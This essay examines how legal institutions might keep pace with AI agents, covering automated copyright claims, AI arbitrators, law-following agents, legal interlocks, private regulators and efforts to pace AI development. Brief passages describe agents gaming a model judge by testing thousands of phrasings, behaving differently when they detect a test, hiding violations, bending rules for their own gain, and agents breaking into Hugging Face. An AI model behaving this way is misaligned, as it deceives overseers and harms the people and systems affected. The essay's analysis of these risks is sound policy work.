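YouTube has run something like a court at machine speed since 2007. Owners of songs and films give the company copies of their works, and a program named Content ID compares every new video with them. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, track its audience or take the advertising money. According to YouTube's transparency reports, about 2.2 billion claims went through the system in 2024, or about 70 a second, and software made more than 99% of them without a person looking at the video.

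Uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of claims. In the first half of 2021, they disputed 3.7 million of 722 million claims and won about 60% of those disputes. So at least 2.2 million claims, about 0.3% of the total, were wrong or not worth defending. The true share is probably higher, because some uploaders don't notice a claim, don't know they can dispute it, or are afraid of losing their account. If uploaders disputed only one bad claim in ten, about 3% of all claims would be bad.

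Correcting a claim takes much longer than making one. A dispute goes first to the company that made the claim, so the company judges its own claim at this stage, and it has 30 days to answer. If it rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal and, by persisting, eventually force the company to either drop the matter or go to court. Software can also recognise a melody much more easily than it can tell whether a parody uses the melody lawfully.

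Two men in the United States used such a system to collect over $20 million in royalties by falsely claiming, from 2017, to own more than 50,000 songs, mostly by Latin American musicians. Prosecutors charged them in 2021, and in 2023 a court sentenced one of them to almost six years in prison. The automatic system had enforced their false claims for about four years before the slow legal system intervened.

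### Automated judges

Content ID finds matches but does not interpret contracts. Newer systems can read both sides' arguments and draft a decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private courts that companies can agree to use, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The software summarises each side's claims, lets the parties correct the summary and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and signs it.

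The human signature reassures the parties, but it also limits how many cases the system can decide. An arbitrator who spent two hours on each draft could sign about 1,000 a year. Deciding millions of small disputes between agents would require either thousands of arbitrators or judgments that nobody checks. The case for unchecked judgments depends on how reliable the software is.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a fictional war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some had precedent on the defendant's side. Sympathy influenced the judges, but the model followed precedent. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they tested GPT-5 on which state's law should govern a car accident. The model gave the legally correct answer every time, while human judges did so in 52% of cases.

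Jonathan Choi reached a less favourable conclusion in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He asked models about the ordinary meaning of legal terms and found that their answers depended heavily on how he phrased the question and which model he used. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model may apply a clear rule consistently and still give inconsistent answers about a vague word. Parties tend to settle disputes over clear rules, so the disputes that reach court disproportionately involve vague words.

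Agents could exploit this weakness. An agent with access to the model that will judge its case could try thousands of phrasings overnight and submit the one that wins most often, whereas a human lawyer cannot rehearse a case repeatedly in front of the actual judge.

Kolt also points out that many legal agents will run on the same few models and so share the same biases and mistakes. Suppose 1,000 contracts contain the same ambiguous clause, and any judge, human or AI, has a 10% chance of misreading it. If 1,000 people each judged one contract, about 100 would get it wrong, and the conflicting rulings would encourage appeals. A single model that always read the clause the same way would have a 90% chance of getting all 1,000 right and a 10% chance of getting them all wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but if the model were wrong, there would be no conflicting rulings to alert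 anyone to the mistake.

### Agents that obey the law

Courts would matter less if agents seldom broke the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their owners and commit crimes when it is useful. A human employee might refuse, resign or report the boss, partly for fear of prison. O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties directly on agents, without treating them as people, and requiring the strictest compliance from agents that act for the government.

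An agent that reliably obeyed the rules would cut enforcement time almost to zero for any breach it could recognise. Kolt doubts that fear of penalties could make an agent this reliable. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, described law as it looks to a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him. An agent with that attitude would look for profitable conduct just inside the rules, or outside them where nobody could see. Kolt prefers the attitude that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described, in which people use a rule as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct.

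Nobody yet knows how to build that attitude into an agent or test for it reliably. Kolt reports that telling an agent to comply with the law sometimes helps. But agents often recognise a test and behave differently during it, and more capable ones might hide their violations. Kolt also notes that the document Anthropic uses to shape how its Claude models behave does not list obeying the law among its absolute constraints.

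A perfectly obedient agent would still do harm where the law has a gap, as pricing agents do when they keep prices high without an agreement. Obedience shortens enforcement time, but somebody still has to notice the gap and write a rule to fill it.

### Checking each act in advance

Blycha and colleagues would put the check outside the agent. In their design, a public registry links every agent to a legally responsible person or company, which attaches a contract to the agent in both ordinary language and code. A program called a legal interlock compares each proposed act with the contract and blocks any that the contract forbids. If a purchasing agent may spend up to $10,000 and tries to place a $12,000 order, the interlock blocks the order. The owner can also cancel the agent's authority, and other companies' interlocks will then block dealings with it.

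The contract can refer to outside legislation as it stands when the agent acts, so an amended law could take effect for every registered agent almost at once. But somebody would first have to translate the amendment into terms the program can apply, which is easy for a spending limit but hard for a ban on misleading statements. The design relies on another AI model for vague standards, so Choi's objection applies again.

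Blycha and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A badly drafted contract could do more harm than no contract. If two companies' interlocks conflict, the system usually detects this only after the act, unless the companies have agreed in advance that both must approve. A contract between two companies does not settle what they owe an outsider whom their agents jointly harm. People asked to approve unusual acts may click "yes" without thinking. The design has no published test results, though simulations are under way on a supercomputer.

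Agents outside the registry could ignore all of this. The design relies on registered companies refusing to deal with them, and there are early signs that some companies would. According to a news report cited by Blycha and colleagues, banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there is no agreed standard for verifying an agent, finding out what the customer allowed it to do or deciding who pays when it goes wrong. The banks have slowed agents down without a new law, but customers may move to banks that let agents in.

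### Private regulators

Someone still has to write good rules and keep them up to date. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield suggest giving this job to private firms. A government would set targets, such as a maximum rate of fraud, and license private regulators to meet them. Each AI company would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators, which would compete for customers. The regulators could use the newest technology, pay high salaries and change their methods within days. The government would no longer have to write detailed rules, but it would have to check whether the regulators met its targets.

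The plan leaves the choice of goals to elected politicians and gives the work that must be done quickly to private regulators, which can act faster. But these regulators would get their income from the companies they supervise, and companies may prefer a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top marks to many risky mortgage investments, and the banks that sold them paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent such leniency by withdrawing the licences of regulators that fail.

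That depends on the government noticing the failure. Fraud losses might show up within months. But if a government had set targets for leaded petrol in 1926, the targets would probably have covered severe poisoning among workers, and the private regulators could have met them every year while children breathed the exhaust. Regulatory markets can speed up the search for ways to prevent a known harm, but they do much less to reveal harms that nobody has recognised yet.

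### Busier agencies

Governments could also use AI. Kolt mentions a Brazilian city that used it in 2023 to draft an ordinance on water meters, and similar plans in the United Arab Emirates and the US Department of Transportation. But drafting takes up little of the time needed to make a contested law, as the stalled American rule on AI evidence shows.

Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that incentives hold agencies back more than a lack of capacity does. Officials who have already decided what they want could use AI to produce more impressive justifications for it. He is replying to Nick Caputo, a scholar of AI governance, who argues that AI could help agencies perceive, reason and remember better, and could make their decisions easier for outsiders to examine.

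Broughel's best example is public comment. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider the important ones before they adopt it. Writing a detailed comment used to take a lot of work, so anyone who sent one probably had something at stake and knew something useful. In a government survey of 52 offices, almost all reported that comments had led to some substantive change in their rules. AI can now produce an expert-sounding comment with almost no effort from the sender, so a comment's polish is no longer good evidence of the sender's stake or knowledge.

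Suppose an agency has time to read 100 comments closely. If it receives 100 and 60 come from people with real knowledge, it reads all 60. If AI raises the total to 10,000 and the agency picks 100 at random, it will on average read fewer than one of those 60. The knowledgeable people may then stop writing. Comments that took little effort to produce were a problem before modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, were fake.

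The agency could use AI to sort the comments, and Caputo replies that Congress, the courts and the public could use it to check the agency. AI might restore some of the value that comments lose when they become easy to produce, since a program could check a comment's factual claims instead of judging its style. But this would help only if someone in Congress wanted the results. Faster analysis would also help opponents of reform, as it would have helped the mill owners and the Ethyl company.

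### When fast institutions go wrong

Even if every proposal worked as intended, speed would bring new problems. Rules might change too fast for people to know them. Kolt also fears that software might write opinions nobody could understand, or hold people to a standard of care no human could meet, such as watching for thousands of risks at once. A small business without an agent could then break the law every day, however hard it tried to comply.

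Kolt's other worry is perfect enforcement. Police and regulators have always missed most minor offences, which leaves people some room to break a bad law, live differently and show others that no harm follows. Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and became one of the abolitionists' most powerful speakers, though American law at the time allowed his owner to reclaim him. A government that caught every fugitive would have sent him back before he gave his first speech. Kolt also fears that people who want to challenge a law in court could face penalties before a judge had heard them.

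Whoever controls the enforcing agents would also gain power. A company might direct them to overlook its own offences, and an authoritarian government might use them against critics. Kolt gives the example of an agent that bends the law in its own favour by drafting lenient regulations for cryptocurrency, which it trades. A mild version of this has already happened at Anthropic, which credits several Claude models with helping to draft the document that guides Claude's conduct.

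Slow institutions let harmful practices spread, while fast ones may fix a mistaken rule in place before anyone can object. A simple calculation shows how the two risks compare. Suppose that a practice does harm worth h a month while lawmakers study it for T months. The chance that their rule is mistaken starts at p and falls as they learn, reaching about 37% of its starting level after τ months. A mistaken rule costs L before somebody repeals it. The expected cost is

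hT + pL × e^(−T/τ)

and it is lowest when lawmakers wait for

T = τ × ln(pL / hτ)

or act at once if pL is less than hτ. Let h be $1 million, p 40%, L $100 million and τ six months.

| Situation | Best wait | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 11.4 months | $17 million |
| Harm ten times as fast | none | $40 million |
| Mistakes ten times as costly | 25.2 months | $31 million |
| Both | 11.4 months | $174 million |

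Faster harm is a reason to act sooner, but lawmakers also have reason to wait if a rule would be hard to repeal. When both conditions hold, any choice of timing has serious drawbacks. The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that lawmakers learn steadily and want to get the rule right. It also treats the rate of harm, h, as constant, although a spreading practice does more harm each month.

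L is probably the most useful quantity to change. Lawmakers can lower it by making early rules temporary, so that a mistaken rule expires unless somebody renews it. American regulators ran price bands for shares as a trial for six years before making them permanent. However, businesses that profit from a temporary rule will lobby to extend it, and a rule built into millions of agents might be hard to remove after it has legally expired.

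### Slowing the agents

Batch auctions and trading halts slow software down inside a single market. In ordinary trade, some rules let buyers reverse a purchase without slowing it down. Consumers in the European Union, for example, can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, so they can undo many mistakes, including those made by a shopping agent. The drawback is that sellers cannot be sure for two weeks that a sale is final.

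A company that slowed only its own agents might lose business, as restaurants that answered late did in the Microsoft simulation. Limits on speed therefore work best when they apply to everyone in a market, which requires somebody able to impose them.

Slowing the development of AI, for example by pausing training, would reduce the rate at which new kinds of conduct appear. It would not make existing agents bargain or change prices less often. If some ability of AI systems doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in the three years a legislature spends on a law, and the systems end up 512 times as capable in that respect. If it doubles once a year, the increase is eightfold, and the law has a much better chance of fitting the systems it was written to govern.

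Cooperation also takes time to develop. Two firms may learn over several years that keeping promises benefits them, but only if the options and rewards stay roughly the same. When a technology keeps changing what each side can do, past experience becomes a poor guide, and neither side can tell whether the other's new behaviour is a betrayal or an adjustment to the change. Not all progress has this effect. Cheaper housing or better shipping mostly gives people more of something familiar, while a general-purpose technology can change many relationships at once.

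Virginia Postrel argued in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) that societies improve through open-ended experiment and competition, and that people who want to control the future usually stifle it. Her argument is a serious objection to letting any central authority decide how fast technology may advance, since the authority would have to guess which discoveries to delay. But Postrel also thought that experiment depends on commitments that people can understand, enforce and expect to last. If technology changes so quickly that nobody can make such commitments, someone who shares her values might support slowing it down.

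### Attempts to pace AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory announced a pause, and each could say that its rivals would carry on.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The appeal was unusual because it came from the head of a leading laboratory. Blycha and colleagues cite it as a sign that AI leaders now want more than research and public information about the risks. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The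 news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

Neither promise commits a company to a particular pace. Evaluators inside a company can tell the public what it is building, which would make a later agreement easier to verify, but the company can keep building as fast as before. Getting companies to coordinate their pace is harder, partly because of cartel law. If competitors agree to delay their products, they restrict supply, and customers may pay more. A court might accept safety as a reason for the delay, but companies would want the government to approve the agreement first.

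The American government showed little interest in slowing AI down. President Trump promised at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta's delay shows that a company can slow down on its own when it sees a danger, but not that every company will, or that those that do can hold back for long.

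Six technology companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary and sets no limit on the pace of development. The United States and China also agreed that month to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel could speed up the response to an accident, but it would not make accidents less frequent.

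The clearest slowdowns so far have followed accidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September it paused the training of its latest models after further incidents, and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. These pauses show that a laboratory can stop within days. A two-week pause gives engineers time to fix a fault, but it gives legislators almost no help, because it is just over 1% of the three years that a major law may take.

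Commercial pressure will also test any longer commitment. On 2 November, seven weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic filed an amended registration statement for its initial public offering. In the statement, which Blycha and colleagues quote, the company warns investors that the law is unclear on when an agent's actions bind the customer who uses it. Shareholders may welcome a slower pace while courts settle the question, or they may want the company to sell as many agents as it can before a rival does.
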